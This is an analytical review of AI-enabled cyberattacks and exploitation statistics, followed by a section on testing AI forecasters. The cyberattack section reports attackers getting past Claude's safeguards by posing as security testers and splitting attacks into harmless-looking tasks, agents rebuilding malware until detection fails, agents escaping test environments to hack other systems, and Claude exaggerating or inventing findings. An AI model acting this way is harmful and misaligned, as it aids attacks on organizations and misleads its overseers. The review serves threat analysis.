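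### Extortion and espionage with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in an extortion campaign. The campaign may have hit at least 17 organizations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent searched thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, collected passwords, disguised malware and copied data. It then used stolen financial records to work out how much to demand from each victim, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data rather than lock the victims' files the way ordinary ransomware does.

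Anthropic concluded that AI lets one person do the work of a criminal team. But this person was probably not a beginner, since they gave the agent detailed instructions on how to break in and which targets to prioritize, and falsely told it they were an authorized security tester. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Its operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude explored networks, exploited flaws, tried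 stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as breaking in and taking data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then reviewed the results in two to ten minutes.

Anthropic estimated from the number and pace of requests that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. The figure therefore measures the amount of work the AI did, not its importance. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

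Outside researchers complained about the lack of detail. In the comments on Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025), readers discussed a post by the critic djnn, who wanted traces that defenders could look for on their own networks. One reader pointed out that the attackers had mostly used open-source tools, and wondered whether such traces were what defenders needed. The same reader cited the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who thought most organizations mainly needed to improve their basic defenses. The critic still had a good point about verification, because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces. Outsiders have to take its word for the attribution and the 80–90% figure.

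### A zero-day probably developed with AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale against a popular open-source tool for managing computers. The exploit would have let someone who already had a user's password skip the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone. Google alerted the developers, which it said "may have" prevented the attack, and there are no known victims.

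Google based its belief on the exploit's code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, because a criminal would have little reason to add either. It is weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and had a model write the exploit. Google also pointed out that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic: a built-in exception contradicted the login rule. Fuzzing tends to miss such mistakes because they don't cause crashes. Language models are getting good at spotting them, though people can spot them too.

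*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the account holders had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, as the espionage group did. Most attackers in the sample therefore used AI to prepare attacks, and fewer used it to carry them out.

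Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The accounts were not a random sample, because the researchers picked those with enough detail to classify the techniques.

### The PaperCut break-ins

PaperCut makes software that schools and businesses use to manage printing. On August 27, 2026, it disclosed two flaws in this software, which attackers had already exploited as zero-days, according to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. Four days later, an attacker who probably speaks Russian downloaded the announcement along with the patched and unpatched versions of the program. GreyNoise, a company that records attacks with a network of internet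 sensors, reconstructed what followed:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 31, 14:44 | The attacker starts with an empty workspace |
| August 31, 18:39 | First break-in at a real target, in Australia |
| August 31, 21:00 | Full control of that target's network |
| September 1, 08:30 | The mass attack begins, reaching 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| September 2, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

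The attacker used hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's Codex software with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They broke into at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers belonged to educational institutions, probably because these are PaperCut's main customers. The agents collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 servers.

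The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 organizations, partly because it had not followed up on many of the break-ins when GreyNoise last looked. Successful follow-ups took between 5 minutes and 2 hours and 24 minutes. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker planned to demand ransoms or pass the access on to other criminals.

Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes the same campaign using the attacker's own working files. The firm found them in a directory the attacker had left open to the internet, while it was investigating an attack on one PaperCut server. They included an AI assistant's notes on what it had finished, what was blocking it and what to do next, so that a later session could continue the work. The attacker's software sorted failed attempts by cause and could retry them up to 100 times. Blackpoint Cyber found no new exploitation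 technique and concluded that AI had mainly reduced the human effort needed to develop the attack and keep it running against hundreds of systems.

People still directed the campaign. A user interrupted one scan, and the software once prompted the attacker for permission to continue. The attacker also gave the agents a list of 28 countries to avoid, beginning with Russia and China, but 20 of the compromised servers were in countries on that list. GreyNoise does not know why the agents did not follow their instructions. Blackpoint Cyber found that the attacker edited the list during the campaign, which may explain some of these cases.

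Ordinary defenses sometimes still worked. A Cloudflare firewall blocked the attack on at least one target, and some of the full takeovers relied on other flaws that had been public since 2021. The PaperCut campaign is the best documented of these cases, because two firms studied it and GreyNoise published network addresses and file fingerprints that others can check.

### Two reports from September 2026

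In September, Google said it had not seen attackers use fully autonomous attack systems against real targets, but it described a criminal who came close. ITPro reported that this person took over an organization's cloud computers, then used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and prepared instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in under six hours.

That month's report from Anthropic, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covered misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. When a product did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority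 and copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts.

Anthropic also described criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. In one operation, they stole over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. These tokens give access to accounts without a password. In another operation, they started with a single stolen token and gained full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

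Anthropic argued that automatic rebuilding of malware shifts the burden back onto defenders. Attackers used to have to spend time on new tools when defenders added a detection rule, and now an agent can do that work for them. The company qualified its argument with "at least in theory", which is sensible because changing a file's appearance defeats tools that recognize particular files but may not defeat those that watch what programs do, since the malware still has to steal the passwords.

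### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, by far the largest loss in these cases. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in November in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. Futurism reported that month that Binance's investigation found the thieves had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

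It is unclear how much AI mattered to the theft. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that Binance's hijacked AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The thieves brought no AI of their own, so the theft depended on AI only if Binance's tool gave them access that they could not have obtained another way, such as through a hijacked employee account.

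The theft is therefore poor evidence for the prediction that machine learning would make attacks stronger. It better fits another argument from the 2021 agenda, that intruders can take control of an AI system when its surroundings are insecure. The criminals linked to ShinyHunters did something similar on a smaller scale when they stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks, partly to attack other organizations.

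### From patch to exploit without human approval

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a fully autonomous attack two months after saying that it had seen none. The system, called exploit_agent, compares popular web applications before and after each patch to find the flaw that the patch fixes, then writes an exploit and runs it without human approval. Riley reports that Google found it on an exposed server, connected to several language models. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and a comment in the settings file was in Russian.

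Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that this was the first attacker Google had identified who used language models to automate everything from finding the flaw to breaking in. In the May case, AI had apparently helped with the flaw and the exploit, but people were planning the attack. A person was directing the agents in the PaperCut campaign.

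"No human in the loop" describes only the steps between the patch and the attempted break-in. A person still set up the system and supplied the access keys for the models. The server held victims' data, but it also held scripts for guessing passwords, so the data alone does not show how often the AI-written exploits worked.

AI agents have also broken into systems without an attacker directing them. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems, and the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as December 2026, according to Reuters, citing Bloomberg.

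### Scoring the 2021 warning

Hendrycks and colleagues warned that machine learning could increase the accessibility, potency, success rate, scale, speed and stealth of attacks. The cases support some parts of this warning much better than others:

| Predicted increase | Evidence for | Evidence against, or missing | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | PaperCut: under four hours from an empty workspace to the first break-in | No matching attacks without AI for comparison | Strong |
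| Scale | PaperCut: 395 organizations in about two days; tokens from over 40 companies in 34 hours | Criminals already attacked in bulk before AI | Strong |
| Accessibility | Anthropic reports ransomware developers with few technical skills | The main campaigns had experienced or well-funded operators | Moderate |
| Potency | One zero-day probably developed with AI | Mostly known techniques and public tools | Weak |
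| Success rate | Automatic retries after failures | The espionage group got into only a handful of about 30 targets | Very weak |
| Stealth | Malware that agents rebuild until security products miss it | Autonomous tools leave noisy traces | Mixed |

Whether AI has made attacks accessible to less skilled people is hard to judge, because a report can show that an attacker relied on AI without showing what they could have done alone. Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between attackers' technical skill and the rest of their risk score. This is consistent with skill mattering less than it used to, but Claude graded the skill based on what people typed and which tools they used, so someone who lets an agent do the work may look less skilled than they are. The clearest examples of dependence on AI come from Anthropic's August 2025 report, which described North Korean workers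 who had fraudulently obtained programming jobs and seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without Claude. Their dependence was easier to see than a hacker's because they had to appear competent every day.

Potency could mean cleverer attacks or more damaging ones. The cases provide little evidence of cleverer attacks, but attackers did not need new techniques to steal a lot of data. One of the criminals' victims in Anthropic's September report, a technology provider, lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. Criminals caused huge data breaches before they had AI, so the size of a theft is weak evidence of what AI added to it.

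Calculating a success rate requires a count of attempts, which attackers rarely leave behind. But Blackpoint Cyber found a list of 291 failed targets from September 1. On 60 of them, the attacker's commands had run, but the software could not create an administrator account. The owner of one of those servers would probably call that a successful break-in. Retrying may well have increased the number of victims, since GreyNoise counted a little over 223 compromised servers by the end of that day and 440 by the end of the next. New targets were also added to the list, so retries explain only part of the increase.

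AI can make an attack harder or easier to detect, depending on which part of the attack it handles. Google's May report describes malware padded with harmless code to hide its purpose, including one program that checked 32 times whether daylight saving time was in effect. Padding like this takes the attacker almost no effort. But agents that act freely inside a network try many things quickly, and Google said in November that the traces they leave make them easier to detect for now. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can slow the agents down or restrict what they try, but the attack then loses some of its speed.

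### What case reports cannot show

The reports don't show how common such attacks are. Anthropic wrote that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it had chosen the most notable and novel ones. Developers also see only the use of their own models. If an attacker runs an openly available model on private computers, no developer has a record of it, and a security firm may not realize that AI was involved.

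The incident reports probably overrepresent careless attackers. Blackpoint Cyber could read the PaperCut attacker's notes because the attacker had left them open to the internet, and Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server. More careful groups may be using better systems that nobody has found. The reports also lag behind what AI can do. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, during the period its report covered, so its cases show what attackers did with weaker models.

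The reports also do not show what would have happened without AI. Anthropic tries to estimate "uplift", meaning how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, but it has no comparison group. A skilled person could have studied the PaperCut patch and written the exploit, perhaps in days instead of hours. That delay would have helped only organizations that installed the patch in the meantime. Statistics on how fast attackers exploit flaws can help estimate what difference AI makes, but they cannot settle the question for any one attack.

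The companies that publish these reports also have their own interests. Google, GreyNoise and Blackpoint Cyber sell security products or services. WDBO noted that Anthropic was planning a stock market listing when it published its September report. In its report on the espionage campaign, Anthropic argued that the abilities attackers had misused also make Claude crucial for defense. Publishing a dramatic case can advertise both a model's power and the company's vigilance. But Anthropic also has reasons to play down misuse of its products, and it reported embarrassing details, such as how easily a false job description had got past Claude's safety training.

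Victims have their own reasons to stay silent, including the risk of lawsuits and further attacks. Developers rarely name victims and usually can't say what an attack cost them. Information about failed attacks is just as scarce, even though it would help defenders learn which protections work. GreyNoise's report is unusual in mentioning the firewall that stopped the PaperCut attacker.

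## Statistics on how fast flaws are exploited and patched

Case reports can't show whether attackers have gained ground overall since 2021. For that, researchers count flaws and attacks, mostly with these five measures:

- Zero-days per year: the number of zero-days that came to light in a year.
- Time to exploit: the days from a flaw's disclosure, or from the release of its patch, to the first known attack that uses it. It is negative if the attack came first.
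- Time to patch: the days from a patch's release to its installation.
- Share exploited: the share of disclosed flaws that attackers are known to have used.
- Dwell time: the days an intruder spends in a network before the victim finds out.

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of zero-days, counted 90 for 2025. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, publishes figures on dwell time and time to exploit. It measures time to exploit from the patch, whereas Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* measures it from disclosure. Zero Day Clock, a public website, combines the US government's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities with three other catalogs and counts each flaw in the year when a catalog first listed it.

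| Year | Zero-days | Flaws newly listed as exploited | Patch to first attack (mean days) | Disclosure to first attack (mean days) | Dwell time (median days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 106, since revised down | 479 | 32 | 518 | – |
| 2022 | 63 | 504 | 32 | 405 | 16 |
| 2023 | 100 | 623 | 5 | 296 | 10 |
| 2024 | 78 | 868 | −1 | 115 | 11 |
| 2025 | 90 | 852 | −7 | 44 | 14 |
| 2026, to August | About 88 | 674 | – | – | – |

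Mandiant's figure of 32 days covers 2021 and 2022 together. Going by the table, attackers have become much faster, but the yearly number of zero-days shows no clear trend up to 2025.

### Why time to exploit can be negative

Published averages for 2025 range from −7 to 44 days, mainly because people start and stop the clock at different events:

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Mean for 2025 |
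|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch release | First known attack | −7 days |
| Zero Day Clock | Public disclosure | First detected attack | 21.5 days |
| Rapid7 | Publication | Listing in the US catalog | 28.5 days |
| Flashpoint | Disclosure | First observed attack | 44 days |

The −7 figure appears in Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*; the 21.5 appears in IT Brief New Zealand (2026); and the 28.5 appears in Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026). Suppose attackers start using a flaw on May 1, its developer discloses and patches it on May 20, and the US catalog lists it on May 23. The time to exploit is −19 days by Mandiant's definition and 3 days by Rapid7's.

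The mean time from patch to exploitation is negative when attacks before the patch outweigh those after it. For example, if attackers used seven of ten flaws an average of 25 days before the patch and the other three an average of 35 days after it, the mean would be (7 × −25 + 3 × 35) / 10 = −7 days. That split is realistic, since 97 of the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant analyzed for 2023 (70%) were zero-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

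A negative mean doesn't show that most exploited flaws are zero-days, although IT Brief New Zealand takes it as a sign that they are. If attackers use one flaw 100 days before its patch and nine others 10 days after theirs, the mean time from patch to exploitation is −1 day, but only one flaw in ten is a zero-day.

Patching is still useful when the mean is negative. In the example with ten flaws, users had over a month on average to protect themselves against three of them. Patches help even after a zero-day attack, because other attackers start using the same flaw later. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 case in which at least two groups used a flaw before its patch came out and three more used it afterward.

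The figure of 44 days causes some confusion because two unrelated statistics share it. SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* gives it as Mandiant's average for 2020 and early 2021, and Flashpoint reports it for 2025.

### Slow attacks that have not happened yet

Flashpoint's average fell from 745 days for 2020 to 44 for 2025, the steepest drop in any of these series. Some of the drop may be an artifact, because any slow attacks on recent flaws have not happened yet. Suppose attackers always exploit half of the flaws they use after 10 days and the other half after 1,000. At the end of 2025, the average would be 505 days for flaws disclosed in 2020, but only 10 days for flaws disclosed in early 2025.

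This problem arises if Flashpoint sorts flaws by year of disclosure, but it doesn't say how it sorts them. It also doesn't say whether its average includes zero-days. If it doesn't include them, the average can't be negative.

The same caution applies to the mean of −8 hours that Zero Day Clock showed on July 23, 2026. Flaws disclosed that year had been public for less than seven months, so attacks that began later than that could not yet appear in the data. Elsewhere on its site, Zero Day Clock avoids this problem by tracking every year's flaws for only the first 90 days after publication.

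Dates of first attacks are also uncertain. According to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, victims and security firms often don't disclose them, or give only a month or quarter. In one 2025 campaign against Oracle's business software, Charrier and colleagues date the first zero-day attack to August 9 but mention suspicious activity from July 10. Using the earlier date would lower that flaw's time to exploit by 30 days, so more thorough investigations tend to shorten the measured time.

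### Counting rules

Google has revised its zero-day counts several times. Google (2023) reported 41 zero-days for 2022 and 69 for 2021. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024), the first review Google and Mandiant wrote together, gave 106 for 2021. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) cites a Google figure of 63 for 2022. Charrier and colleagues now call the 100 zero-days of 2023 the record, so Google must have since lowered its count for 2021.

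Zero-days increased by 43% from the revised count to the 90 for 2025, and the starting year was unusually low. Using the original count of 41 would make it seem that they had more than doubled.

Stronger defenses can also raise the number of zero-days counted. Phones have become harder to break into, so attackers sometimes need three or more flaws for one attack, and each counts as a separate zero-day. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025, a much smaller share than in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser makers' protections work, though they add that attackers have become better at hiding.

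Different counts can differ even in the direction of change. From 2024 to 2025, Google's zero-day count rose by 15%, while the number of flaws newly listed in Zero Day Clock's catalogs fell by 2%. Rapid7 counted only newly disclosed flaws with high severity scores and confirmed exploitation, and its count more than doubled, from 71 to 146.

The meaning of "zero-day" also varies between sources. IT Brief New Zealand reports that over 80% of the exploited flaws tracked by Zero Day Clock were zero-days, while Flashpoint classifies over 80% of known exploited flaws from the past four years as n-days. In one of its charts, Zero Day Clock counts a flaw as a zero-day if a catalog listed it as exploited on or before the day its CVE record appeared, whether or not a patch existed.

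### Signs of a change in 2026

Most of the fall in Mandiant's average time to exploit came too early for AI-written exploits to explain it. The average fell from 63 days for 2018 and 2019 to 5 days for 2023, but models suddenly improved at writing exploits in 2026. Criminals have found other ways to speed up. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that the median time between one group breaking in and handing access to another fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes this to closer cooperation, in which the first group installs the second group's malware during the break-in.

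If AI has changed overall exploitation trends, the change should show up in 2026. For *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group looked for it in data from January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The number that Google rates as high risk rose from 28 to 75, a fourfold increase in the monthly rate.

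Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that exploited flaws rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026. Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, so n-days rose from about 3 to about 7. August 2026 had 22 zero-days. Without that month, the 2026 average would be about 9, slightly above the 2025 average.

Zero Day Clock's catalogs also show an increase in 2026, from 71 newly listed flaws a month to 84, or about 19%, compared with 67% in Google's data. It is therefore fairly safe to say that attackers are exploiting more flaws than in 2025, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Catalog listings had already grown by 81% between 2021 and 2024. Almost half of the increase since 2021 comes from website software and its plugins, while the monthly number for operating systems has hardly changed.

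Google says it is possible that n-days grew because attackers are using AI to study patches and published exploits. This is plausible, since the PaperCut attacker did so. Another possible explanation is that attackers had more flaws to choose from, as monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. If attackers exploited a constant share of disclosed flaws, the number they exploited would also roughly double.

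AI probably contributed to the rise in disclosures, but it can't be the only cause. Yearly submissions to the national vulnerability database grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to US government figures cited in *Google* (Greig, 2026). More organizations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the number of records even if nobody finds more flaws. Anthropic's credited findings make up only about 0.5% of the year's records.

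### The share of flaws that attackers use

Google found that attackers had exploited 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. This share is a poor measure of whether attackers or defenders are ahead. If an AI tool reports 5,000 harmless bugs, the share falls, but nobody is safer. It can also rise later, as attackers exploit more of the recently disclosed flaws.

Zero Day Clock's data can help companies decide which flaws to patch. According to Zero Day Clock, attackers use 2.7% of flaws with a critical severity score within 90 days of publication, compared with 0.9% of those with a high score. But 61% of the flaws attackers used had scores below critical, so a company that patched only critical flaws would miss most of the flaws attackers use.

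AI-found flaws may deserve more attention than average. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably discovered by AI let an attacker run code on someone else's computer over a network, compared with 26% of other flaws. The researchers think this largely reflects where people point their AI tools. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Google considers such cases an early indicator rather than an established trend.

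### Whether users patch faster

Users don't seem to be installing patches faster, though doing so would reduce the damage from faster exploitation. Verizon's annual breach study reportedly puts the median time to patch at 43 days, up from 32. A company that took 43 days to install the BeyondTrust patch would have been exposed for more than five weeks after the first attacks.

A median also doesn't show how long the slowest users, such as many hospitals, take to install patches. Users may have become slower partly because flaws are being discovered faster, which leaves a security team of the same size with far more disclosed flaws to patch.

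Victims have become faster at noticing intruders. SecurityWeek reports that the median dwell time fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, before rising to 14 in 2025. Some of the decline has little to do with better defense. Google Cloud notes that ransomware shortens dwell time, and Mandiant found that in 44% of ransomware cases the attackers themselves told the victim about the intrusion. The recent increase is weak evidence that defenses got worse, because Mandiant handled many cases of espionage and of North Koreans who had fraudulently obtained IT jobs, both of which had a median dwell time of 122 days.

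The share of victims who first discover a break-in themselves is a slightly better sign of progress. It rose from 37% in 2022 to 52% in 2025, though it too depends on which victims hire Mandiant.

### Speed and harm

None of these measures counts victims or losses. The PaperCut attacker broke into hundreds of organizations, but a flaw in PaperCut's software counts the same in a yearly total as one that a spy agency uses against a single ministry. Exploits started only 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, so even a large increase in exploited flaws would leave most kinds of break-in unaffected. Email phishing fell from 22% of intrusions in 2022 to 6% in 2025, as chatbots that could write convincing messages became widely available. Phone scams partly replaced it, rising to 11%.

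Financial losses, ransom payments and the number of serious incidents would be better measures of harm, but they are also flawed. A single theft, like Binance's in October 2026, can dominate a year's losses, and many victims never report their losses. Ransom payments can fall even when the number of attacks doesn't, because victims have better backups or criminals ask for less.

Mandiant's investigators did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and traced the vast majority to ordinary human and organizational failures. Their judgment covers a wider range of break-ins than any count of flaws, but it predates the models that made exploits easy to write. The figures for 2026 support the 2021 warning about faster and more frequent attacks better than they support the prediction that attackers would gain an advantage over defenders. That prediction depends on how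 much harm attacks do as well as how fast they are.

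## Tests of AI forecasters on past and future events

The accuracy of forecasting tools, a goal of the 2021 agenda, is easier to test than the agenda's prediction about attackers and defenders, because researchers can check whether each forecast event happened.

### How forecasts are scored

The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

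(p − y)²

A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Researchers average the scores over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect to score 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), but a worse 0.30 by claiming to be certain that it will happen. Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which a forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%, doesn't reward this because 51% and 99% count as the same answer.

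Good calibration isn't enough to show skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the election of a pope from 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about who will win. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecast is more helpful, but it looks poorly calibrated because one in five of the favorites won instead of one in ten. The Brier score, on which lower scores are better, does rank the second forecaster ahead, with 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

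These scores are tiny because nearly all of the 100 questions were easy. Brier scores are therefore hard to compare unless forecasters answer the same questions. Researchers usually compare an AI system with the crowd, the combined forecast of everyone who answered a question on a forecasting website. This is a demanding standard. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that on Metaculus, one of the main websites, the whole crowd consistently did better than a group of its 5 to 30 best members.

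### How a language model makes a forecast

Halawi and colleagues, who include Jacob Steinhardt from the 2021 agenda, built a system that most later ones resemble. It works in four steps:

1. Search. A language model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for each. For an election, it might look for news about campaign finances and the economy as well as polls.
2. Select. A cheaper model rates the articles for relevance and summarizes the useful ones. The forecasting model gets the 15 most relevant summaries.
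3. Reason. The model restates the question, lists reasons why the event might or might not happen, weighs them and gives a first probability. It then considers base rates and whether it is being over- or underconfident, and adjusts its answer.
4. Combine. Two versions of GPT-4 produce three forecasts each, and the system averages the six after trimming the extremes.

The researchers had trained one of the two versions on examples of reasoning that led to better forecasts than the crowd's. The system scored 0.206 without this training or any news. Most of the improvement came from adding news search, which lowered the score to 0.186, and adding the trained version lowered it further to 0.179.

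Newer systems mainly use the same methods more heavily. GreeneiBot2, which won a Metaculus contest for bots in spring 2026, runs several search services at once and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that winning bots used about 1.7 sources of research on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. This correlation may not be causal, because people who build careful bots probably do other things well too.

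The language model itself also matters a lot. A simple Metaculus bot that did one search, made five forecasts and combined them came second in Metaculus' results for the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026, none of Metaculus' simple bots reached the top ten, so engineering seems to have become more important among the leaders. Metaculus estimates that good engineering improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

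### Tests on past events

The 2021 agenda suggested testing forecasters on past events. This lets a researcher score a thousand forecasts in a day instead of waiting months for the answers.

Hendrycks and Steinhardt helped carry out the first large test of this kind. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced Autocast, a collection of 6,707 questions from three forecasting contests and over 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by date. The models could read only articles published before a question closed. On true-or-false questions, the best model was right 65% of the time and the crowd of human forecasters 92%, while guessing would get 50%. Larger models and access to news both improved results.

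Two years later, Halawi and colleagues tested their system on 914 questions, all from after their models' training data was supposed to end. It scored 0.179, and the crowd scored 0.149. The system was well calibrated overall but rarely gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, even when the evidence was strong. The researchers suspected that safety training had taught the model to hedge.

They also reported that the system beat the crowd, 0.240 to 0.247, when it answered only if the crowd was unsure, the question was fairly new and at least five relevant articles were available. Only 22% of the forecasts met these conditions. Both scores are only slightly better than the 0.25 that anyone gets by always saying 50%, and the system needed the crowd's forecast to select which questions to answer. A more useful finding was that the system could improve the crowd's forecast despite being less accurate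 overall. A weighted average of the two scored 0.146 on all questions, slightly better than the crowd alone.

FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* praised the study but objected to its title. Halawi and colleagues had called a difference of 0.02 "a large margin" when comparing models with guessing, and their own system trailed the crowd by 0.03. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting, acknowledged that it would lose business if simple systems were already superhuman.

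### The 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, tested it on 177 Metaculus questions about events that had already been decided. The bot was 87.7% accurate and the crowd was 87.0% accurate, a difference well within the margin of error. Phan and colleagues called the bot superhuman because it matched the crowd, which forecasts better than most individuals.

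Critics found problems within days. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on LessWrong, one reader searched Google for the bot's example question, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024, and limited the results to pages from before October 2023. Google dated the first result, an article, to August 2022, but its publisher had since added news from April 2024. A bot that found this article could have read about the events it was supposed to predict.

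Danny Halawi ran the bot on 324 newer questions, where it scored 0.195 and the crowd scored 0.141. The bot's score was only about halfway between the score for always answering 50% and the crowd's. Halawi also found that the bot's language model, GPT-4o, could name the person who became speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023. Phan and colleagues had assumed that the model's knowledge ended that month, and the Metaculus questions included one about the speakership. Some readers reasonably wanted someone else to repeat Halawi's test before they trusted it, but the bot's forecasts were also inconsistent. It put the chance of Iran having a nuclear weapon at 35% before 2030 and 30% before 2040.

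FutureSearch added that the bot beat the crowd only after the researchers had adjusted its probabilities, and asked whether the crowd would have won with the same adjustment. It proposed calling an AI superhuman only if it consistently beats the crowd on many randomly chosen questions from a good forecasting website. By that standard, calling the bot superhuman was at least premature.

### How later information leaks into the past

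Articles that change after publication are only one way for the future to leak into a test. Paleka and colleagues describe several others:

- The choice of questions can give away the answer. Halawi and colleagues' questions had all been settled by January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The answer had to be yes, because a "no" would not be known until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions had this flaw.
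- Search engines rank old pages using new knowledge. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently features the city's virology institute, which became world famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.
- Models may know about events after their official cutoff date. GPT-4o denied knowing of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023, but gave the date when told that its knowledge extended to that month. Paleka and colleagues admit that it could have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a visit in advance.
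- The model may find human forecasts of the same event, so an AI that "matches the crowd" may simply have copied it.

Researchers can partly solve some of these problems, for example by using only questions for which either answer would be known by now and only events from after the model's release. But *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that what a model learned in training can leak into tests even when researchers restrict the dates. Paleka and colleagues could not show that leaks had raised any system's score. They argue that nobody can rule this out, which is a good reason not to base a claim of superhuman ability on such tests.

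The problem is worst for the pivotal historical events that Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind. Every current language model has been trained on text that describes the peaceful end of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1962, but they would have far less training data. The choice of events would also hint at the outcomes, because a list of turning points includes the wars and collapses that happened but leaves out most of those that people feared and that never happened. A model that always predicted war or collapse would do well on such a list. A fair test would also need the non-events, but historians have written much less about them.

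### ForecastBench

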